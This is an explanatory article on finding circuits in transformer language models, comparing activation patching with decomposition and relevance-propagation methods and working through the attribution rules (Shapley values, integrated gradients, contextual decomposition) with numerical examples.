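# Finding circuits in transformers by decomposition and relevance propagation instead of patching

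## Circuits, patching and the idea of decomposing a run

A circuit is the small part of a neural network that carries out one particular behaviour. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a trained network does from its internal computations. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, made up of nodes, such as attention heads, and the edges that carry one node's output into another. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

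Researchers usually find circuits by overwriting a value inside the model, running the rest of the computation, and measuring how much the output changes. A smaller group of methods works from an unmodified run, writing the values it produces as sums and attributing each term to the component or input it came from. Both approaches start from the same description of a transformer.

### The transformer as a graph

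A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each position, which token comes next. In a transformer, every position has its own vector, which starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token and its place in the text. Each layer then adds to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and components affect one another only through what they add to it.

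GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and the usual test animal of this literature, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). At any position, then:

final residual stream = embedding + outputs of 144 heads + outputs of 12 MLPs

There is no approximation in that line (bias terms aside, which count as one more constant in the sum).

Attention heads move information between positions. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three vectors by multiplying with three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key at every position j up to i, scales the results, and puts them through a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Those numbers are the attention weights Aᵢⱼ. The head's output at position i is

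outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W · valueⱼ

where W is the head's output matrix. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves come apart: queries and keys settle which positions the information comes from, while values and the output matrix settle what arrives. With the weights held fixed, a head is a linear function of the residual stream. The weights themselves are anything but linear.

MLPs work on each position separately. An MLP multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a wider vector, applies an activation function to each entry (each entry is a neuron), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. ReLU, the simplest activation function, sets negative numbers to zero. Many newer models, including Llama 3, use a gated MLP, which multiplies two intermediate vectors entry by entry.

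Layer normalization rescales the residual stream vector before each attention layer and each MLP, and again at the end. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A common variant, RMSNorm, only divides by the root mean square. After the final normalization, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

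Whatever a component adds to the residual stream stays there, so each node has an edge to every node in later layers, not just those in the next layer. Even for GPT-2 small, the graph in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) has about 32,000 edges. The number depends on the researcher's choices, such as whether to count a head's query, key and value inputs as separate nodes and whether to give each token position its own copy of the graph.

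### Three test tasks

Three small tasks recur throughout this literature, because earlier researchers had already worked out circuits for them by hand.

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured success by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranks the right name higher 99.3 percent of the time. The paper's circuit has 26 attention heads, and its core follows a procedure that a person might use. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. The "S-inhibition" heads use this information to steer the "name mover" heads away from "John", and the name movers then copy the remaining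 name into the output.

In the greater-than task, the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit ending above 32 is correct. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, scored GPT-2 small by the total probability on valid endings minus the total on invalid ones, which came to 81.7 percent. The MLPs of the last four layers do most of the computation, and a few attention heads pass them the start year.

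Docstring completion comes from Python code, where the documentation of a function lists its arguments in order. An invented prompt of the same form:

```
def send(self, user, path, size, mode, last):
    """make a report

    :param path: folder name
    :param size: page count
    :param
```

The next token should be "mode", the argument that follows "size" in the definition. The known circuit for this task is in a four-layer transformer that has attention heads but no MLPs. The three tasks are a useful set for judging a decomposition method because docstring completion tests its treatment of attention in isolation, while greater-than reveals whether it treats MLPs badly.

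### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in the one respect under study. For IOI, take the Mary-and-John sentence as the original. As the counterfactual input, Wang and colleagues used the same sentence with three unrelated names, for instance "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". The grammar survives and the tokens line up, but no name repeats, so nothing marks out an indirect object. To test a single head at the last position:

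1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the head's output.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the stored one. Every later layer recomputes from the altered residual stream.
4. Record the new logit difference.

With M for the metric, the effect of component c is

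effect(c) = M(original run) − M(original run with c patched)

averaged over many prompt pairs. A positive effect means that the component was helping the right answer. (Some papers subtract the other way round, so signs need checking before anyone compares scores.) If the original logit difference is 3.5 and it falls to 2.3 after patching, the head's effect is 1.2.

Instead of taking the replacement from one counterfactual prompt, researchers also commonly ablate with zeros or an average activation. Wang and colleagues found zeros noisy in practice, perhaps because later components rely on a typical nonzero value. The choice of counterfactual also largely defines the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that swapping a name for a random one turns IOI into the task of preferring the right name to a random name, which differs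 from simply producing the indirect object.

Which run receives the patch matters too. If a behaviour needs two heads at once, putting a counterfactual activation for either head into the original run breaks the behaviour and exposes that head, but putting one head's original activation into the counterfactual run restores nothing. If either head alone is enough, damaging one in the original run has no effect, but restoring one in the counterfactual run recovers the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found similar redundancy when they disabled all the name movers together. The logit difference dropped by only 5 percent, because other heads, which they called "backup name movers", took over the copying.

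Patching one component at a time also mixes the component's direct effect on the output with its effects through later components. Path patching separates them by replacing the activation only along a chosen route. For example, Hanna and colleagues gave the logits the output that MLP 10 would have had for a war beginning in 1701, while layer 11 still received the ordinary output. They built their circuit by repeating this backward from the logits, as did Wang and colleagues.

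Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), automates that search. It starts at the output and works back through the graph, replacing one edge at a time with its counterfactual value. If the replacement shifts the model's output distribution by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. On the greater-than task it kept 68 edges, all of which were also found in the manual analysis, but results on other tasks varied considerably with the metric and the type of replacement.

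Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from a gradient, the slope of the metric with respect to each activation:

estimated effect(c) = (original activation − counterfactual activation) · gradient of M at c

Attribution patching does not require a separate rerun for each component. Edge attribution patching applies the same formula to the activation that travels along each edge, so it scores edges rather than nodes.

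The slope at the original activation can be misleading if the function curves between that activation and the counterfactual one. Integrated-gradient versions therefore average the slope at several points between the two. Mueller and colleagues used five steps and tested two versions, one that interpolates the model's inputs between the two prompts and one that interpolates its internal activations.

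### Scoring a circuit

Once a method has ranked the nodes or edges, somebody has to decide whether the top of the ranking is a good circuit. The standard test keeps the circuit intact and ablates everything else. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the task score, usually a logit difference, N is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Zero means that the circuit recovers nothing and one means that it matches the full model. The score can exceed one, since a circuit may omit components that were working against the right answer. GPT-2 small has such heads for IOI: Wang and colleagues found two that push down the name they attend to.

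A circuit's faithfulness depends on the baseline m(∅), which varies with the ablation. Suppose the full model scores 3.5 and a circuit scores 2.8. If the counterfactual prompts use unrelated names, the fully ablated model favors neither Mary nor John, so m(∅) is near 0 and faithfulness is 0.80. If they swap Mary and John, the fully ablated model favors John as strongly as the full model favored Mary on the original prompts, so m(∅) is −3.5 and the same circuit's faithfulness is 0.90. Faithfulness figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the ablations match.

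The hand-built circuits do well on tests of this kind. Wang and colleagues' circuit keeps 87 percent of the logit difference, measured by a slightly simpler calculation that leaves out the baseline. On the greater-than task, Hanna and colleagues' circuit alone reaches a probability difference of 72.7 percent, against 81.7 percent for the whole model. When they instead corrupted the circuit and left the rest of the model untouched, the probability difference fell to −36.6 percent.

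A circuit can be highly faithful and still incomplete. If a model contains two identical mechanisms and needs only one, a circuit with either of them will be faithful. Wang and colleagues tested for completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then comparing their behavior. Removing random sets of heads revealed little difference. A greedy search for the worst case found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 in the logit difference, or 87 percent of the original score. The circuit, which is the best known in the field and a benchmark for new methods, therefore omits components that the model can use as backups.

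### Writing the output as a sum

Patching tests what would have happened in a different run. Because the residual stream is additive, we can also ask how much of the model's actual output came from each component.

At the last layer this is a matter of arithmetic. Take an invented model whose residual stream has two entries. Let the logit of "Mary" be the first entry after normalization and the logit of "John" the second, so that the logit difference is the first minus the second. The model uses RMSNorm. Four sources add to the stream at the final position:

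| Source | Vector added | First minus second | After dividing by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Head A | (5, 0) | 5 | 1.0 |
| Head B | (−1, 1) | −2 | −0.4 |
| MLP | (2, −1) | 3 | 0.6 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 6 | 1.2 |

The root mean square of (7, 1) is 5, which gives the divisor in the last column. Head A contributes 1.0 to a logit difference of 1.2, the MLP contributes 0.6, and head B subtracts 0.4. The contributions add up to the quantity they explain, a property this literature calls conservation. This decomposition required only one run on one prompt.

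This calculation is called direct logit attribution. Wang and colleagues used a version of it to check their name mover heads. They multiplied each head's output by the unembedding vectors of the two names and found that the more a head attended to a name, the more it added in that name's direction (a correlation above 0.81). They warn that these products are not properly scaled because they skipped the normalization step.

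Hanna and colleagues also applied direct logit attribution to the greater-than task. The outputs of MLPs 9 and 10, multiplied by the unembedding matrix, raise the logits of only the years after the start year, which clearly shows a greater-than operation. The attention heads' strongest direct effect is to raise the logit of the start year itself, which is a wrong answer. Hanna and colleagues infer that these heads matter because they give the later MLPs the year to exceed. Direct logit attribution misses that role because it covers only the final step from residual stream to logits, and this is its main weakness. The same problem arises with the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit. They work by changing where the name movers attend, so the method attributes most of their influence to the name movers.

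The natural remedy is to continue the decomposition, since the input to MLP 10 is also a sum of earlier outputs, and so is the input to each component that produced them. If every operation were linear, one could expand the logits into a sum over complete paths from input tokens to output. Elhage and colleagues did this for very small transformers without MLPs, setting normalization aside and keeping each head's attention pattern as a separate factor. A model the size of GPT-2 small has too many paths to list. Even if we count only attention heads and let a path pass through at most one head per layer, there are 13 to the power of 12 paths, about 23 trillion, before distinguishing token positions. Practical methods therefore carry totals from layer to layer instead of listing the paths.

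### Where exact addition fails

Nonlinearity is a bigger obstacle than size. In four places in a transformer, the input is a sum, but the output does not split into a separate part for each term.

- Attention weights depend on a product of queries and keys. Suppose sources A and B supply 1 and 2 to a query, and 3 and 1 to a key. The score is (1 + 2) × (3 + 1) = 12, of which A alone accounts for 3 and B alone for 2. The other 7 comes from A's query meeting B's key and the reverse. The softmax then makes each weight depend on the scores at all the other positions as well.
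- Normalization divides every contribution by a number that depends on all of them. In the invented model above, deleting head A leaves (2, 1) in the stream, and the divisor shrinks from 5 to about 1.58. The logit difference falls from 1.2 to 0.63, a drop of 0.57, although head A's contribution was 1.0.
- Activation functions bend. ReLU applied to 3 − 2 gives 1, while ReLU applied to 3 and to −2 separately gives 3 and 0.
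- Multiplicative gates, in models that have them, multiply one part of the stream by another. If A supplies a 2 on one side and B a 3 on the other, the output is 6, and without either source it is 0.

The normalization example shows that a contribution and a patching effect can differ even when both are correct. The example has one layer and no downstream MLP for the change to affect, so the difference can be much larger in a real model.

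Any method that traces contributions past the last layer needs a convention at these four places. One option is to freeze the attention weight or the divisor, treating it as a constant at its value in the run, which makes the step linear. Another is to compute the joint piece, called the interaction term, and assign it by a rule. The model doesn't determine which convention to use, so two decomposition methods can give different scores to the same head on the same prompt.

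Contextual decomposition splits every activation into a relevant part, which it attributes to a chosen source, and an irrelevant remainder, and carries both forward through the layers. Its transformer version is called CD-T. Information flow routes (IFR) starts at the output and keeps the edges whose vectors are closest to the sum they feed into. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with an output score and distributes it backward, layer by layer, among the components that produced it. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, a hybrid that replaces the gradient in attribution patching with LRP's coefficients. Unlike the other three methods, relevance patching still needs a counterfactual input, because its formula includes the difference between two activations.

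| Family | Direction of tracing | Unit scored | Counterfactual input needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | None; one rerun per component | Node | Yes, unless the replacement is zero or a mean |
| Path patching and ACDC | Backward from the output, by repeated reruns | Path or edge | Yes, unless the replacement is zero or a mean |
| Attribution patching, including edge and integrated-gradient forms | Backward, by gradients | Node or edge | Yes, in the usual form |
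| Contextual decomposition, including CD-T | Forward from a chosen source | Input token or node | Not for the split itself |
| Information flow routes | Backward from the output | Edge | No |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Backward from the output | Input token, neuron or larger node | No |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | Backward, by LRP coefficients | Node | Yes |

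## Dividing a nonlinear output among its inputs

If a step f is linear and its input is a sum a + b, then f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), so each part has its own share of the output. This fails for squaring, since (2 + 3)² is 25 but 2² + 3² is 13. The missing 12 is the cross term 2 · 2 · 3, which would be zero if either part were zero.

The interaction term is what remains of the output once each part has credit for what it produces alone:

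I(a, b) = f(a + b) − f(a) − f(b) + f(0)

The f(0) term is needed because some functions have a nonzero output when the input is zero, and subtracting both f(a) and f(b) would subtract that output twice. f(0) is zero for squares, products and ReLU.

With more than two sources, every group of two or more has its own interaction term, which game theorists call a Harsanyi dividend. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) write a network's output as the sum of its value at a baseline input, a solo effect for each input variable, and an interaction effect for each group. In their toy example, a classifier scores a photo as a study room by 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. The book alone adds 3 to the score, and another 2 is added only if all three objects are present.

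The example for the rest of this section is a product, since transformers multiply in both their attention heads and their gated MLPs. A signal x meets a gate g, and two sources feed both. Source A supplies 1 to x and 2 to g, while source B supplies 3 to x and 1 to g:

(1 + 3) · (2 + 1) = 1·2 + 3·1 + (1·1 + 3·2) = 2 + 3 + 7 = 12

A alone produces 2, B alone produces 3, and together they produce 12, so their interaction contributes 7. The network gets the 12 by multiplying 4 by 3 and never forms the 7 as a separate quantity, so every way of splitting the 7 between A and B fits its computation equally well. Scoring A therefore requires a rule for dividing the 7 that the computation doesn't provide.

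### Splitting the product

The most cautious rule credits a source only with terms that depend on nothing else:

share of A = x_A · g_A = 1 · 2 = 2

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) states this as the general principle of CD-T. Terms that depend only on the relevant part stay relevant, and everything else goes to the irrelevant part, which here is 10. If B is the chosen source, the relevant part is 3 and the irrelevant part is 9, which again includes the 7.

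With the gate frozen at 3, the product is linear in x:

share of A = x_A · g = 1 · 3 = 3

Suppose the output is the product of x and y, where A contributes 1 to x and 2 to y, and B contributes 3 to x and 1 to y. If we freeze y at 3, A gets 1 · 3 = 3 and B gets 3 · 3 = 9, which add up to the output of 12. If we freeze x at 4 instead, A gets 4 · 2 = 8 and B gets 4 · 1 = 4. A's share of the output is a quarter or two thirds, depending on which factor we treat as the frozen switch and which as the signal. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri et al., 2025) traces the practice of freezing attention weights to a "signal-take-all" rule from earlier work on recurrent networks.

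Without a reason to prefer one factor, we can give half of the output to each and then divide each half among that factor's own terms:

share of A = ½ · x_A · g + ½ · x · g_A = 1.5 + 4 = 5.5

B gets 4.5 + 2 = 6.5. The halving also corrects the simple gradient calculation, which multiplies each factor by its slope and adds the results. The slope of x · g is g with respect to x, and x with respect to g, so that calculation gives 12 + 12 = 24, twice the true output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues include the half rule in RelP to avoid this "spurious doubling".

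The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Add the sources one at a time, record how much each raises the output on arrival, and average over every possible order. Two sources have only two orders:

- A arrives first and raises the output from 0 to 2, then B raises it from 2 to 12.
- B arrives first and raises the output from 0 to 3, then A raises it from 3 to 12.

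A's average is (2 + 9) / 2 = 5.5 and B's is (10 + 3) / 2 = 6.5, the same as under the half rule. That is no accident of the numbers. Expanding the half rule gives

½ · x_A · (g_A + g_B) + ½ · (x_A + x_B) · g_A = x_A · g_A + ½ · (x_A · g_B + x_B · g_A)

which is A's solo term plus half of the interaction. The Shapley value is the same thing, because A gets none of the interaction when it arrives first and all of it when it arrives last. The match breaks with three factors. Suppose A supplies the first two and B supplies the third. A rule that gives each factor a third of the output credits A with two thirds, while the Shapley value still gives each source half.

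The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly, because n sources have 2ⁿ subsets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 sources. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would need around 2 × 10⁴³ evaluations. But a method that only separates a relevant part from an irrelevant part has two players, so it only has to average over the two orders in which they can be added.

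Proportional rules divide the output by the size of what each source brings. Using the solo outputs as the measure of size,

share of A = 12 · 2 / (2 + 3) = 4.8

and B gets 7.2. This is most natural for a plain sum, where LRP sends relevance back to each term according to its share of the total. It becomes unstable if the terms nearly cancel, because the denominator approaches zero.

The last convention works with slopes. Give each source a dial, a for A and b for B, that scales everything it supplies:

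f(a, b) = (a + 3b)(2a + b) = 2a² + 7ab + 3b²

Turn both dials from 0 to 1 together and add up the slope with respect to a along the way. That slope is 4a + 7b, or 11α when both dials stand at α, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 5.5. This is the integrated gradients method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. In general,

share of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

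where x is the input and x′ is the baseline. Moving the dials one after the other would also be a legitimate path. Turning up A first gives A 2 and B 10, and turning up B first gives A 9 and B 3. These are the two orders of arrival, so the Shapley value is an average over paths that follow the edges of the square, and integrated gradients take the diagonal.

Deleting A leaves 3 · 1 = 3 and changes the output by 9. Deleting B changes it by 10. The two effects add up to 19, which is 7 more than the original output of 12, because each deletion removes the entire interaction between A and B, so the sum counts it twice.

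### ReLU and the bias term

In the earlier example, ReLU(3 − 2), A supplies the 3 and B the −2. The interaction is 1 − 3 − 0 = −2. The slope at an input of 1 is 1, so freezing it credits A with 3 and B with −2. The Shapley value averages each input's effect over the two orders in which they can be added. A adds 3 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its share is 2. B changes nothing if it comes first and subtracts 2 if it comes second, so its share is −1.

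This time integrated gradients give the same division as the frozen slope, because the slope is 1 along the whole path from (0, 0) to (3, −2). The two path-based conventions therefore disagree on one of the simplest functions in deep learning, though they agreed on the product.

The difference matters more when a neuron is off. If A supplies 2 and B supplies −3, the output is 0. The slope is also 0, so freezing it assigns 0 to both sources. Integrated gradients do the same. The Shapley values are 1 for A and −1 for B. B keeps the neuron off, and a circuit search with frozen slopes would miss that.

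For smooth activation functions, the frozen quantity is the ratio of output to input, f(z)/z, which differs from the slope. SiLU, which multiplies z by a sigmoid (an S-shaped function between 0 and 1), turns an input of 1 into 0.731, but its slope there is 0.928. If that input is the sum of 3 and −2, freezing the ratio assigns them 2.19 and −1.46, which add up to the output. Multiplying by the slope would instead give 2.78 and −1.86, whose sum exceeds the output by more than a quarter.

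Bias terms are constants that a layer adds to its result, so they don't come from any source. Suppose A contributes 3, B contributes −1 and the bias is 2, for a total of 4. The simplest policy assigns the 2 to the bias. The usual LRP rule includes the bias in the denominator, so the bias absorbs its share of the relevance. Arras and colleagues point out that token scores therefore add up exactly to the logit only if every bias in the model is zero, and they recommend setting the biases to zero to check an implementation. A softmax has the same effect without a bias parameter, because its outputs are positive even when all its inputs are zero.

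Hsu and colleagues instead divide the bias b in proportion to absolute size, a rule they take from an earlier version of contextual decomposition:

new relevant part = r + b · |r| / (|r| + |i|)

where r is the relevant part and i the irrelevant part before the bias. A ends up with 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and B with −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The purpose of the rule is to stop the bias from affecting the relative magnitudes of the two parts. It succeeds if they have the same sign. In this example they don't, and the ratio of their sizes goes from 3 to 9. Signed proportions would preserve the ratio, with 6 for A and −2 for B, but they explode when the parts nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, A would receive 60 from a bias of 2.

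A bias inside a nonlinearity can create an interaction by itself. In ReLU(2 + 2 − 3) = 1, sources A and B supply 2 each and the bias is −3. Neither source exceeds the threshold alone, so the neuron computes a logical AND and the whole output is interaction. The Shapley value gives each source 0.5 if the bias is treated as fixed background, but gives A, B and the bias 1.33, 1.33 and −1.67 if the bias is treated as a third player. Freezing the ReLU's slope gives them 2, 2 and −3.

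### Which properties each rule keeps

Theorists have tried to choose among these rules by listing properties that a good rule should have, which they call axioms. The most useful ones here are:

- **Conservation** (also completeness or efficiency): the shares add up to the output, or to its difference from the output at a baseline.
- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one source only, and the outputs differ, that source gets a nonzero share.
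- **Dummy:** a source that never affects the function gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same shares, however differently they are written.
- **Linearity:** the shares for a weighted sum of functions are the weighted sums of the shares.
- **Symmetry:** sources that play interchangeable roles get equal shares.

Linearity is useful in circuit work because the usual metric is the difference between two logits, and an input's score for that difference should equal its score for the first logit minus its score for the second.

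Conservation guarantees sensitivity only in the narrow case that the definition describes. To see how the rules treat a source that only controls another, suppose A supplies just the 2 in the gate and the signal is B's 3. The output is 3 · (2 + 1) = 9, and without A it would be 3. The table lists A's share in this variant alongside the other properties.

| Rule | A's part of the original 7 | Do the shares add up? | A's share if it feeds only the gate | Same however the function is written? |
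|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source alone | 0 | No | 0 | Yes, biases aside |
| Gate frozen | 1 | Yes | 0 | No |
| Half rule | 3.5 | Yes | 3 | No, once products are nested |
| Proportional to solo output | 2.8 | Yes | 0 | No, if applied layer by layer |
| Shapley value of the whole function | 3.5 | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | 3.5 | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| Deletion | 7 | No | 6 | Yes |

The zeros are a serious problem for finding circuits because some important components feed the gate, such as the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, which redirect other heads' attention. Even a rule with no zero in that column can assign zero to a source that affects the output. Under the Shapley value, a source's solo effect can cancel against its half of the interaction. If A supplies 1 to x and −1 to g, and B supplies 1 to x and 3 to g, the output is 2 · 2 = 4. A's share is −1 + 1 = 0, yet deleting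 A changes the output to 3.

The shares assigned by the half rule depend on how a function is written. Suppose three sources each supply one factor of the product x · y · z, which equals 12. The half rule gives them 3, 3 and 6 if the product is computed as (x · y) · z, but 6, 3 and 3 if it is computed as x · (y · z). The Shapley value of the whole function gives each source 4, but applying the Shapley average separately at each multiplication gives the same uneven shares as the half rule. Methods that work through a transformer step by step therefore don't inherit the Shapley value's guarantee.

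Sundararajan and colleagues make the same complaint about LRP and about DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference input. Their counterexample has two networks that compute the same function:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1. Dividing that output in proportion to each node's signed inputs, with no share for the bias, gives x₁ and x₂ shares of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second. The whole discrepancy comes from leaving out the bias. If the bias gets its own share, the shares in both networks are 3 for x₁, −1 for x₂ and −1 for the bias. This agrees with Deng and colleagues' proof that, in a ReLU network, the basic LRP rule reduces to multiplying each input by its gradient, which depends only on the function the network computes. The objection is therefore weaker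 against that version of LRP than against versions that redistribute the bias or handle products.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies implementation invariance on the ground that scores could otherwise carry information about the architecture. That information would contaminate an explanation of a prediction for a user, but a circuit is a claim about the architecture, and two networks with identical behaviour can have different circuits. The axiom still makes sense for the part of the network downstream of a component, where writing the same function in an algebraically equivalent form shouldn't change a score.

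### What the theorems settle

The best-known result is Shapley's, from 1953. Once we fix what the output would be for every subset of sources, only one rule satisfies conservation, symmetry, dummy and linearity together. The proof that Sarpong and Commey outline breaks the output into pieces, one for each group of sources, where a group's piece appears only if all its members are present. The dummy axiom gives no share of a piece to sources outside the group. Symmetry and conservation together give the members equal shares, and linearity lets us add up each source's shares across the pieces. In the product the pieces are 2, 3 and 7, so A gets 2 + 3.5. The 7 is split equally because of the symmetry axiom, which is a standard of fairness and has no counterpart in the network's arithmetic.

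Integrated gradients have a uniqueness theorem too. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a proof that methods based on a path are the only ones that always satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and conservation, and they show that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry. They acknowledge that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also satisfy all these axioms. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign the entire output to x₁, the variable that sets the minimum, while the Shapley value assigns half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

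So the axioms can be satisfied together, but at least two rules satisfy them and give different shares. Both rules also need a baseline, which the axioms don't specify. Sarpong and Commey take f = x₁ · x₂ at the point (1, 1) and compute integrated gradients of ½ each from a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from a baseline of (1, 0). The baseline also changes the shares in the running product. If A supplies 2 to the gate on every prompt, its absence can mean a return to this typical value instead of zero. Only the 1 that A supplies to the signal is then specific to the prompt, and A's Shapley share falls from 5.5 to 2.5. Choosing a baseline is similar to choosing between zero and mean ablation in patching, and it matters just as much.

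Deng and colleagues approach the disagreement from the interaction terms. They expand the network around a baseline as a Taylor series, a sum of powers and products of the inputs, and classify each term by the variables it contains. They then show that fourteen existing methods all have the form

share of i = weighted sum of solo effects + weighted sum of interaction effects

and differ only in the weights. The Shapley value divides an interaction equally among its members. Integrated gradients divide it by the power to which each variable appears, so a term x₁² · x₂ · x₃² goes 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5 instead of a third each. This also explains the agreement on the running product, because A and B each appear once in 7ab. Occlusion, which is deletion applied to inputs, gives the full interaction to every member and counts a three-way term three times.

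Attribution methods can be judged by three principles. First, the Taylor expansion a method uses should leave little of the output unexplained. Second, the effect of a group of input variables should be assigned only to variables in that group. Third, each effect should be assigned in full and counted only once. The Shapley value, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT satisfy all three. Occlusion violates the third. Basic LRP violates the first, because in a ReLU network it reduces to first-order terms. A version of LRP that treats positive and negative contributions separately violates the second.

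This theory shows clearly what the methods have in common, but there is little evidence for it on real networks. ReLU has no Taylor series at its kink, so the theory needs a smooth substitute. The numerical check used a second-order polynomial and a three-layer network with sigmoid activations, both trained on handwritten digits, and kept only first- and second-order terms. The errors on the network stayed below 3 percent. But the baseline was the input plus random noise, and a short expansion is more likely to work for that than for removing a component outright. The check also left out LRP and the other backward-propagation methods.

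Satisfying the axioms does not make a method reliable. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, any method that is both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing about how the model behaves. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of Shapley-based methods, are both complete and linear. Completeness constrains little even for a function of one variable. If f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, the variable's share at 1, measured from a baseline of 0, has to be 1 whether the function is rising, flat or falling at that point.

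The theorem shows what can go wrong, but not how often. It also covers input features, so it doesn't directly apply to scores for attention heads. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely first, and they find that repeatedly evaluating the model can then outperform many complex attribution methods. If the task is to find which components change an answer when replaced, repeated evaluation is activation patching.

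## Contextual decomposition in recurrent and convolutional networks

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition to explain sentiment classifiers built on the LSTM (long short-term memory network). The LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time, and was then a standard architecture for language. Most existing methods scored single words and had to add up those scores to score a phrase, which works badly for "not good", where "not" reverses the meaning of "good".

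An LSTM carries two vectors from word to word, a cell state c that serves as memory and a hidden state h that the output layer reads. At step t it updates them as follows, multiplying entry by entry:

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory survives, the input gate i sets how much of the new candidate g enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory shows in the hidden state. Each gate is a sigmoid of a sum. For the input gate,

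iₜ = σ(W · xₜ + V · hₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the current word's vector. The other gates have the same form with their own weights, and the candidate uses tanh, an S-shaped function between −1 and 1, in place of the sigmoid.

Here the chosen source is a phrase, and the method splits every cell state and hidden state into a relevant part and an irrelevant part. The relevant part is zero until the phrase begins.

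### One time step

Suppose the text is "not good" and the chosen phrase is "good". In a single unit with invented numbers, "good" contributes 2 to the input gate, the memory of "not" contributes −1, and the bias contributes 0, so the gate is σ(2 − 1 + 0) = σ(1) = 0.731. The same three sources contribute 1, −0.5 and 0.5 to the candidate, which is therefore tanh(1 − 0.5 + 0.5) = tanh(1) = 0.762.

Before anything can be multiplied out, each gate has to become a sum. Murdoch and colleagues average a source's effect over the possible orders of arrival, as the Shapley value does, except that the bias always comes first because this improved their results. The share of "good" in the input gate is

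½ · [σ(2) − σ(0)] + ½ · [σ(1) − σ(−1)] = 0.421

"Not" gets −0.190 and the bias gets σ(0) = 0.5. In the candidate, the shares are 0.602 for "good", −0.303 for "not" and 0.462 for the bias. The product of gate and candidate now expands into nine terms:

| | "good" in candidate | "not" in candidate | Bias in candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" in gate | **0.254** | −0.128 | **0.195** |
| "not" in gate | −0.115 | 0.058 | −0.088 |
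| Bias in gate | **0.301** | −0.151 | 0.231 |

A term is relevant if it involves only the phrase, or the phrase and a bias. The three bold terms are relevant and add up to 0.750. The other six, including the product of the two biases, add up to −0.193. All nine add up to 0.557, the actual product.

The same rule applies to the forget gate, which multiplies the previous memory. At "good" that memory holds nothing relevant, so the product is entirely irrelevant. At the next word, the memory includes the 0.750 from "good". Suppose the forget gate is now 0.9, with 0.6 from the bias and 0.3 from the new word. The cell then keeps 0.9 × 0.750 = 0.675. The method assigns only 0.6 × 0.750 = 0.45 of this to the phrase and the remaining 0.225 to the irrelevant part, because a word outside the phrase helped to preserve it.

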